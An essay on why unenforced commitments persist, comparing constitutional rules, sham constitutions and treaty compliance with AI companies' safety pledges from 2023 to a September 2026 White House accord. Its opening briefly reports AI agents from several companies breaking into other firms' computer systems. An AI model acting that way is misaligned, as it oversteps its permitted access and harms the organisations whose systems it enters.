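# Unenforced commitments: why constitutional rules and AI safety pledges persist when they are routinely breached

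## What an unenforced commitment is

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" from the same day. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. In the months before, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from several companies had broken into other firms' computer systems. The companies that signed promised to check their most capable models more closely and to have outsiders do some of the checks.

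The accord contains no penalty and gives no official the job of enforcing it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that it carries no legal weight, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way".

The comparison is more apt than Trump probably intended, though it seems odd because a constitution is a country's highest law and the accord is not law at all. Constitutions contain rules that legislatures and governments break year after year, while judges decline to step in and no one repeals them. Many American state constitutions, for example, require the legislature to read each bill on three separate days before passing it. Legislatures often skip the reading or quickly read only the title, and in many states the courts will not hear evidence that they did.

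A commitment, whether a constitutional rule or an AI safety pledge, is a body's public, written statement of what it will or will not do. It is unenforced when the body can breach it and no court or regulator makes it comply. Such statements often persist, though one might expect someone to eventually enforce or repeal them.

### Binding in form, enforced in fact

Whether a commitment binds in law and whether anyone enforces it are separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

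American export controls are binding and enforced. In June 2026 the government used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* cites the episode as a de facto market ban.

The three-readings rule is part of the constitution that legislators swear to uphold, but in many states it is unenforced. Courts that follow the enrolled bill doctrine accept the signatures of the legislature's presiding officers as proof that a bill was properly passed, so they won't consider evidence that nobody read it. The term "unenforced rule" is best reserved for rules like this one, which are legally binding but which no court or regulator applies against those who break them.

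The safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are non-binding, meaning breaking them carries no legal penalty of its own. They have also been unenforced for most of the time since.

A non-binding commitment can still be enforced through a different law. Under the deception standard in American consumer law, a misleading public statement is unlawful even if the company had no obligation to make it. Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, has brought cases against companies over promises in their own privacy policies. The Cato Institute points out that the agency could treat the accord's signatories in the same way. The accord would then be enforced without any change to its text. The law firm Baker Botts' October 2026 survey, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal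 enforcement mechanism in the accord, but it also noted that the FTC had opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Tolerance here means something narrower than in ordinary speech, namely a court's or regulator's knowing failure to act on a breach that it could act on. A judge who upholds a statute despite proof that the bill was not read as required is tolerating a breach. A White House adviser who watched a company fall short of its 2023 promises was not tolerating a breach, because the adviser had no sanction to impose. The FTC is harder to classify, because its power to act depended on whether the deception standard covered those promises all along. If it did, the agency tolerated any breach that it knew about and did not act on.

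### AI safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

The accord was the latest in a series. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. These testers would check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it), and to reward outsiders who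 report flaws. The remaining four commitments dealt with public trust. Companies would mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them, publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

Some parts of the White House commitments are easy to check, such as whether a company runs a bounty scheme for reported flaws. Others are almost impossible to check, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The average score was 53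 per cent. They also found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation or to tell the public about it.

The White House had described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues observe that the commitments survived the change of president, unlike Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody had formal power to cancel them, and no company had much to gain from announcing its withdrawal.

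The next round of pledges came on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 organisations had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides American firms, the signatories included Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. They repeated most of the 2023 promises as "current best practices", and each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it applies at each level of capability.

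The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly exact about what goes into a framework. A company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then assesses each new frontier model against its thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model comes near a threshold, the company applies the kinds of safeguards it has described in advance, such as tighter security around the weights or changes to how the model behaves. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promises to give staff clear responsibility for carrying out the framework and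 to be open about how it does so, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree.

This promise is much stronger than any in the 2023 list, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product. But no one gained the power to enforce it. Home governments may evaluate models, contribute to the thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish, but the text does not allow them to block a release. The companies also write the thresholds themselves, so how strict the promise is depends on them.

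Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the practice spread. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. They add that most such risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. The main examples are California's SB 53, which the state's attorney general can enforce, and the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce. The frameworks grew fuller as the legal deadlines approached, but they still had "weak teeth" in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that periodically grades AI companies. Its graders found that some frameworks had no numerical thresholds or no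 genuinely independent audit, and that it was not always clear who had the authority to decide.

The accord of September 2026 added provisions for checking companies' internal controls. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its wording. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should make sure those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

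The four layers include no threshold and no promise to withhold a model, so on the point that matters most the accord commits its signatories to less than the Seoul text does. The accord is also vague about audits. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no method for their work, and no duty to publish what they find. No federal agency supervises compliance. An auditor whom the company picks and pays may still do honest work, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of the result.

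People disagreed at once about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The wording allows both readings. Most of the document describes what companies "should" do, which is the language of advice. The statement closest to a promise comes near the end, and it commits each company to the steps whether or not a law requires them. It follows the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

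All six companies had signed earlier commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul ones, Nvidia had signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI had signed the Seoul ones. Eastland notes that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before the accord called for them.

### Breach, revision and evasion

Three things can go wrong with these pledges, and each leaves different evidence, but critics tend to describe every disappointment as a broken promise.

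A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment whose text still stands. The Seoul deadline is a fairly clear test of whether one occurred. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that four more companies joined the original 16, and that 12 companies had published a policy. At least eight of the 20 had therefore published nothing that METR counted. But the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with no such model might argue that it had nothing yet to write a framework about.

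Revision changes the text of a commitment, after which conduct that would have been a breach is permitted. Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later. A revision may tighten a policy as well as loosen it, and the Seoul text expressly allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the Future of Life Institute thought version 3.0 enough of a step back to recommend that Anthropic reverse it. Revision also makes breach counts misleading, because a company that always rewrites its policy before acting against it will have no breaches, the same as a company that kept its original commitment.

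Evasion follows the letter of a commitment but defeats its purpose. The wording of the 2023 commitments left room for this. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading systems. A company could release a model slightly weaker than its best competitor's and skip the outside red-teaming and the public report without breaking its commitment. When the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, which closed most of the gap for that group. It is hard to know whether any company used the gap on purpose, which is typical of evasion because it doesn't violate the commitment's wording.

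### The questions in dispute

People who study unenforced commitments disagree about why the commitments last, why courts and regulators tolerate breaches, and what ends that tolerance. Four views dominate the debate. They overlap, and a person could hold one about constitutions and another about company pledges.

According to the coordination view, a public rule helps people act together even when nobody enforces it, because each person can expect the others to follow it and can point to it when they do not.

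One view is that commitments last because they are easy to make and easy to ignore, whereas withdrawing one in public attracts attention. An organisation can keep the formal policy for outsiders to see while ignoring it in daily practice, which sociologists call decoupling.

Defenders of judicial and regulatory restraint hold that courts and regulators are often right not to act, since they may lack the knowledge or the standing to police another body's conduct. They also hold that the rule still binds those it addresses.

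On the last view, there is not always a breach to explain. When officials have acted the same way for long enough and others have accepted it, their practice helps settle what the text means. American constitutional lawyers call this historical gloss. Where it applies, conduct that once broke the rule has become part of the rule's meaning.

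## The view that unenforced rules help people act together

According to the coordination view, a written rule helps people decide when to protest, even if no judge will ever apply it. One protester alone achieves nothing, so a person deciding whether to join a protest needs to know that others have seen the violation too. If a president lets the date of an election pass without holding one, everyone in the country can see it and knows that the others can too. People have known the same test for a violation for years, so each can guess when the others will think the government has gone too far.

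Without a shared test of when a government has overstepped, people may have many grievances and still fail to act on them. One group thinks a new tax is unjust, another thinks it is overdue, and neither knows how many of its neighbours agree. Game theorists call an answer a "focal point" when people settle on it because each expects the others to notice it. Constitutions are a good source of focal points because they are public and most people have at least heard of them.

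*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that the Takings Clause of the American constitution, which requires the federal government to pay for private property it takes, was partly a device to help owners resist together. Few state constitutions protected property in a similar way at the time. The owners' property included slaves, so a rule that helps people act together can still protect something terrible.

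### A ruler and two groups of citizens

The best-known formal version of the idea comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast, whose *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power.

The ruler moves first and either respects the rights of both groups or violates those of one, perhaps by seizing its property. Both groups see what the ruler has done, and each decides whether to resist or go along without knowing what the other will choose. Resisting does a group some harm. If both groups resist, the violation fails and the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the violation succeeds and that group has suffered the harm for nothing.

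A ruler who expects both groups to resist a violation leaves them alone, so neither has to resist, but a ruler who expects the unharmed group not to resist goes ahead. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own behaviour if the others kept theirs the same. The two cases differ only in what the players expect, since the players and the stakes are the same.

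Weingast thought that groups would rarely reach the better equilibrium on their own. The unharmed group has to make sacrifices to defend another group's rights, and the ruler can offer it a share of the spoils to stay quiet. The groups may also honestly disagree about what rights each of them has. A constitution, or a pact between their leaders, can give them a common definition of a violation.

His historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories supported the Crown while it drove their rivals, the Whigs, out of local government. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties joined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights in 1689 listed things that no monarch could do without Parliament's consent, such as raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about much, but they now shared a list of limits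 on the Crown.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends the game to any number of citizens. In each period the ruler chooses how much of a fixed sum to keep and how much to give the citizens, and each citizen may protest at a cost. The ruler falls if enough citizens protest, and it always takes at least two. In one equilibrium the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests, because a lone protester would be worse off and change nothing. If citizens can see only what they received, and small protests go unnoticed, every equilibrium is like this.

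Regular elections help solve this problem, partly because their dates are public. Citizens who could not have told each other about their private losses all notice when the ruler cancels a vote. Fearon stresses that this signal comes from holding elections at known times, regardless of who wins. It follows that an unenforced rule is most useful when people can easily see a breach, as they can with a missed election but probably can't when a clerk reads out only the title of a bill late at night.

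### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose that the victim of a violation loses 3, that a group loses 1 by resisting, and that resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. Success cancels the violation, so a victim that resists with the other group's help loses only 1.

| Victim's choice | If the other group joins | If the other group stays out |
|---|---|---|
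| Resist | loses 1 | loses 4 |
| Acquiesce | loses 3 | loses 3 |

Let p be the victim's estimate of the probability that the other group would join. The victim's expected loss from resisting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. It loses 3 for certain if it acquiesces, so it resists if p is at least 1/3.

The other group's choice is harder to explain, since in a single round it would give up 1 to stop something that doesn't harm it. It joins to avoid losses in later rounds. Suppose that if it stays out, the ruler concludes that the groups won't defend each other and takes 3 from it in every later round, whereas joining deters the ruler. People usually care less about later losses, and economists represent this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A loss of 3 in the next round counts as 3δ today, the same loss a round later counts as 3δ², and the whole series adds up to 3δ/(1 − δ). The group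 joins if 1 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least 1/4.

Most people are more patient than that. With δ at 1/2, the group would give up 1 to avoid later losses worth 3. But this calculation assumes that the ruler is certain to target the group next. If the group thinks the risk is only 2 per cent in each round, its expected later loss is just 0.54 even with δ at 0.9, so it stays out.

Tolerated breaches matter because they lower p. Suppose the victim estimates p from experience, and the other group helped resist 6 of the last 10 violations, so p is 0.6. If the other group then fails to help nine times in a row, its record falls to 6 out of 19, or about 0.32, and the victim stops resisting. The record then stops changing, because the other group has no resistance to join and can't show that it would have helped. Both groups can therefore keep tolerating violations even if both would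 now be willing to fight.

A public event can free them. If the ruler does something so blatant that the whole country talks about it, the victim's estimate of p might rise to 0.5. Its expected loss from resisting would then fall to 2.5, less than the 3 it would lose by acquiescing, so it would resist. This can happen without anyone amending the rule or either group liking it any better. The event has to be public because the victim would learn nothing about the other group from a secret report, which would only confirm what the victim already knew.

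### Why powerful people obey constitutions at all

In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the American law professor Daryl Levinson begins by asking why a popular president would accept constitutional limits on a war that most of the country thinks necessary. Lawyers tend to answer that the courts would step in, but judges have no soldiers, so this doesn't explain why presidents obey them. Levinson concludes that a working constitution has to be self-enforcing in some sense, with or without courts.

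If he is right, enforced and unenforced rules differ less than they seem to, because every enforced rule ultimately depends on powerful people complying when nobody could make them. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) also criticises the habit of equating law with a government that can enforce its rules, and points to two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor countries.

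Levinson gives coordination as one of several reasons for compliance. People who would have preferred a different constitution still gain from having a settled one, because the alternative may be endless fighting over the ground rules. The Antifederalists bitterly opposed the American constitution but then accepted it fairly quickly, in large part because they thought a bad law was better than lawlessness.

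He also describes reciprocity, where a party in power may leave its critics alone because it expects to be in opposition one day and will want the same treatment. A reputation for keeping to the rules can similarly win cooperation later.

His remaining mechanisms take time to build up. Parties and interest groups organise themselves around the existing rules and would lose that investment if the rules changed. Some rules create their own supporters, as when newly enfranchised voters refuse to vote away their franchise. People also get used to an arrangement and stop thinking of it as something anyone chose.

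Any of these can keep a rule in place after its original purpose has gone. Levinson expects lasting constitutional arrangements to become both less useful and harder to change. His example is the United States Senate, where every state has two seats, partly because the small states threatened to leave the 1787 convention. This helps explain why bad rules last when many people have built careers and organisations around them, but it is less helpful in explaining the three-readings rule, since hardly anyone has built anything around it.

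Levinson also describes the limits of the written text. The American constitution is precise about matters such as the president's minimum age, where most people care more about having an answer than about which answer it is. On questions people would fight over, the wording is vague, or politicians and judges treat it as vague. They may find a way around even a clear provision if they stand to gain enough.

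For about thirty years after the Missouri Compromise of 1820, slave and free states entered the Union in pairs, so that North and South had equal numbers of senators and each could block the other. The arrangement lasted because both sides gained from it. It broke down in the 1850s, after California had entered as a free state and the South had no promising territory left to restore the balance. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. That is a very large exception, and slavery was the issue with the highest stakes.

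### Rules that people routinely break

The coordination view explains why people obey rules better than it explains why they retain rules they break. In the good equilibrium of Weingast's model, the ruler expects resistance and so commits no violations. A rule that officials routinely break belongs to the bad equilibrium, in which nobody expects anyone else to resist and the text of the rule doesn't affect what anyone does.

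The model also assumes that every violation has a victim who wants to resist it. If nobody wants to resist, there is no coordination problem for a written rule to solve. When a legislature skips the reading of a bill, the public loses a little and the minority party perhaps loses more, but the minority hopes to be in the majority soon and may then want to skip readings itself. Levinson describes something similar in Congress, which has largely let presidents decide when to go to war. Most members were content with this because they could criticise the decision later if the war went badly.

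Defenders of the view can reply that people may still be able to invoke a rule they have long ignored. Legislators in the minority might go years without enforcing the reading requirement and then insist on it for one bill they all hate. Keeping the text in the meantime takes almost no effort, and negotiating a new rule in the middle of a crisis would be hard.

Magna Carta supports this reply. King John agreed to it in 1215 and got the pope to annul it within three months, but in 1628 Parliament still cited it against Charles I, who had been imprisoning people without giving a reason. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* treats the charter as a ruler's promise, with the usual weakness that the government must enforce its own promise. The paper sets out to explain why the charter failed at first and later succeeded.

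But anyone can call an ignored rule dormant, and people remember the rules that were revived better than the ones that never came back. The reply therefore has to predict when revival will happen. The worked example suggests that revival should follow events that many people witness together and should be easiest for rules whose breach is obvious. On that basis, the three-readings rule is a poor candidate for revival.

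Even on the coordination view, breaches may weaken a rule. Levinson quotes the legal scholar David Strauss, who argues that each open defiance of a text makes it a weaker focal point, since one person's cheating encourages others to cheat. If Strauss is right, a rule is unlikely to regain its full strength after legislators have broken it hundreds of times.

### Officials and rules they dislike

In *The Annoying Constitution* (2017), Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, doubts that anyone should expect officials to restrain themselves. He points out that people tend to associate unconstitutional acts with bad ones, although constitutions also stop well-meaning officials from doing sensible things. One of his examples is the one-house veto, which let either chamber of Congress cancel certain executive decisions by itself. Schauer thinks it was efficient, but the Supreme Court struck it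 down in 1983 because the constitution requires both chambers to pass a measure and then present it to the president.

An official who is convinced that a policy is good, and may well be right, will find it easy to believe that the constitution allows it. Schauer thinks self-restraint in such cases is possible but highly unlikely, for political and psychological reasons. He takes this as an argument for giving courts the last word on what the constitution means.

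Weingast could agree with Schauer about officials, since the ruler in Weingast's model obeys for fear of what the two groups will do, whether or not he likes the rule. But Schauer's argument also applies to the groups. If a forbidden policy is popular, most people benefit from it and are unlikely to join the few who object. The three-readings rule is annoying in Schauer's sense because it delays good bills as well as bad ones. A voter who wants a bill passed has little reason to complain that nobody read it aloud.

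Schauer needs an answer to Levinson's question about why officials would obey the court, and Weingast's model provides one. A judge who rules against the government publicly declares a violation in a form that both groups can recognise, which may persuade each group that the other will act. Part of a court's power would then come from its ability to coordinate other people. When courts decline to hear a whole class of cases, as many do with cases about the three-readings rule, people lose that signal along with the legal remedy.

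### Why rival AI companies are in a different game

The coordination view applies fairly well to AI companies and the people around them. Employees, customers and journalists can all put pressure on a company that breaks its word, but often only if enough of them act together. A published safety framework gives them a common test of whether the company has kept its word, and a promise with a deadline works far better for that purpose than a vague one.

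Rival companies face different incentives. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that two companies have each promised to hold back a risky model. Each earns 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that company takes the market and earns 4, while the other earns nothing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by releasing its model whatever its rival does. Releasing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise, and 1 instead of nothing if the rival also releases. In the earlier example, greater confidence in the other group was enough to make the victim resist. Here, even complete confidence that the rival will keep its promise gives a company no reason to keep its own.

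Repeated dealings can still make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each company holds back for as long as the other does, and a single breach leads both to release their models from then on. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while a breach yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good as a breach if δ is at least 1/3. Levinson adds that the terms of cooperation must be clear and the game must continue indefinitely.

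AI companies are badly placed on both counts, because they write their own thresholds and outsiders see little of what happens during training. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead also has little reason to worry about later rounds. Competitive pressure was among Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

The payoffs may be less bleak than this. If lawsuits and security failures cut the value of releasing a model alone from 4 to 2, each company would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to. A believable public promise would then be useful again.

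It is hard to tell which game AI companies are in from what people in the industry say. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone is worse off in both games. The games differ in whether a company would slow down if it were certain that all the others would, and no company has been in that position.

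In September 2026 some of the companies' leaders appeared to be moving towards it. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose AI company the lawsuit calls SpaceXAI, said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Six days later four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

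The plaintiffs come close to accusing the companies of the coordination this view describes. They rely heavily on public statements, which could also lead each company to expect restraint from the others. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

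Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, which he said officials would not need to join. Conversation might be enough if the companies only needed to reassure one another. But if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would need something that changed the payoffs, such as the consistent federal safety requirements that Altman said OpenAI would welcome. Altman also said that the companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting.

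An exemption looked unlikely in any case. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. That would be lawful, but in a prisoner's dilemma it leaves the company with nothing while its rival takes the market.

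## The view that promises last because they are cheap

A more cynical explanation is that unenforced commitments last because those who make them may lose very little by ignoring them. A company that keeps a safety promise while its rivals break theirs, by contrast, may lose its market. Making a promise brings approval at once, whereas the penalty for breaking it comes later, and only if somebody notices and cares enough to act.

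Repealing a rule is also politically risky. A legislator who proposed deleting the three-readings rule would have to tell voters that members pass bills they haven't heard read, and opponents would ask what the legislator wanted to hide. Nobody gains enough from a tidier constitution to put up with that, when keeping the rule only takes a clerk a few minutes of reading out titles. Similarly, a company that withdraws a pledge invites headlines, while one that ignores it usually doesn't.

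The explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. People can make a promise sincerely, find it inconvenient, and then ignore it because that is easier than keeping it or taking it back.

### How organisations separate policy from practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them. The usual explanation had been that such policies make work efficient, but many of those in schools, hospitals and firms bear little relation to daily work. An organisation with the expected departments and programmes looks responsible, which helps it attract money and trust, while one without them is easy to accuse of negligence. A building needs No Smoking signs for this reason, whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, a manager whose plan has failed can cite economic analyses as proof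 of prudence, even if nobody read or believed them.

The policies that an organisation is expected to have often get in the way of its work. Meyer and Rowan consider four ways out and find something wrong with each. The organisation can refuse the policy, but then it loses the support that came with it. It can follow the policy rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but they soon notice that it can't deal with them properly. It can admit that the policy doesn't fit the work, but that destroys the credit it got for having the policy. Or it can promise reform, but that concedes that its present arrangements are no good.

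Decoupling avoids all four problems. The organisation keeps the policy but avoids checking closely whether anyone follows it. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not interfere. Goals become so vague that hardly any result counts as failure. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore figures on cure rates. Inspections continue, but they are largely ceremonial, since a serious one would only create a public record of the organisation's inconsistencies.

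Outsiders help unenforced commitments persist. Meyer and Rowan observe that accreditors, trustees and government agencies tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value because this keeps the relationship more stable than inspection would. Judges who follow the enrolled bill doctrine similarly avoid a quarrel with the legislature by not inspecting its procedure.

Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. Staff who publicly commit to a policy often work hard out of public view to make things turn out well, and assuming they act in good faith may be the best way to get that effort. A company's safety team could be doing careful work that its published framework barely describes.

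They also expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers can tell whether an AI model writes working code, but not whether its developer properly tested its ability to help someone make biological weapons. If the theory is right, the gap between policy and practice should be wider in safety testing than in anything customers can check.

### Constitutions that governments do not mean to keep

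The constitutional scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg call a constitution a "sham" if it promises rights the government doesn't respect. Their 2013 study tried to measure how far countries honour three kinds of rights: personal integrity rights, such as freedom from torture; civil and political freedoms; and socioeconomic and group rights. *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, Law's summary on I-CONnect, explains that the worst scores go to countries that promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them. A dictatorship that never promised free speech may be as brutal as one that did, but its constitution is not a sham in this sense.

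In *Constitutional Variation Among Strains of Authoritarianism*, Law and Versteeg explain why a government would write down rights it means to violate. A state that openly rejects human rights and democracy risks losing acceptance abroad and approval at home, whereas one that endorses them insincerely faces little risk from its own constitution.

Hamoudi (2020), writing about disputes over personal law during the making of the Iraqi and Indian constitutions, calls the tactic promissory fraud, after the common-law wrong of making a contractual promise one never intends to keep. A private party who does this may have to pay damages. Nobody can bring such a claim against the drafters of a constitution, and Hamoudi thinks this makes the tactic more tempting. AI companies have less protection than drafters, since the deception standard may apply to their public statements.

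Suppose that promising a right is worth 5 to a government in aid and goodwill, and that violating the right is worth 4 because the government can then silence its critics. A scandal over the broken promise would lose the government 10 but has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 1. Promising the right and violating it is therefore worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, compared with 5 for promising and respecting it, and 4 for violating it without having promised anything.

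If the government cares so little about approval that the promise is worth only 0.5, the sham is worth 3.5 and the government does better by promising nothing. Law and Versteeg tested something close to this. They reasoned that monarchies can rely on tradition and military regimes on force, so both should need approval less than civilian dictatorships do. As they expected, civilian dictatorships were less likely to write candid constitutions, which don't try to look appealing. This is decent evidence that wanting approval affects what governments promise, but it can't show whether the promises later affect what governments do.

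A harder problem for the theory is that an obvious sham ought to fool nobody. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) points out that North Korea's constitution guarantees free speech and assembly. The essay's I-CONnect version asks how such a document could bring any legitimacy, and why Syria's government would pass a new constitution in 2012 in an attempt to save itself. Meyer and Rowan's account of outsiders offers a partial answer. A foreign ministry that wants to trade with a dictatorship may find it convenient to accept the constitution at face value, even if none of its officials believe it.

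The essay also counts Niger among its shams, because its constitution promised everyone health and education while the country ranked last of 182 on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But a government that can't pay for clinics differs from one that jails its critics. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* argues that long lists of rights give governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike, and lack of money is presumably a common excuse. A score based on the gap between promise and practice doesn't distinguish cynical governments from poor ones.

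### Whether good compliance proves anything

Chayes and Chayes (1993) thought in *On Compliance* that cynicism explained only a small share of treaty breaches. Governments spend years negotiating treaties, and they would hardly take such care over the wording if they thought it didn't bind them. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine for officials, and any who want to break it have to persuade the others.

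Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to other causes. Treaty language is often unclear, sometimes because the negotiators couldn't agree on anything clearer. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited testing "components" of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each test against detailed rules of its own and found that the tests complied. The rules were secret, so no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same reasoning from Moscow. An AI company that interprets its own safety framework is in much the same position as that unit.

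Compliance also depends on capacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change how power stations run and how people drive, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Chayes and Chayes add that some treaties require social and economic changes that take years. They concede that a government may sign a human rights treaty to appease people at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying it out.

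They admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply. It isn't clear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a tendency to comply as a useful working assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered this school of thought with a story about a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that hasn't cut them. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her own district's orchestra may have switched to easier music.

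States can also choose treaties that are easy to keep. Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. When a treaty is shallow, states gain almost nothing by breaking it, so they comply without any threat of punishment. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether they would keep a demanding treaty.

In one model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same amount. Each would gain in the short run by cheating, and as the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about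 37 per cent.

The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues give is mixed but mostly supports their view. The second round of strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a treaty that allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. But several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened without those treaties.

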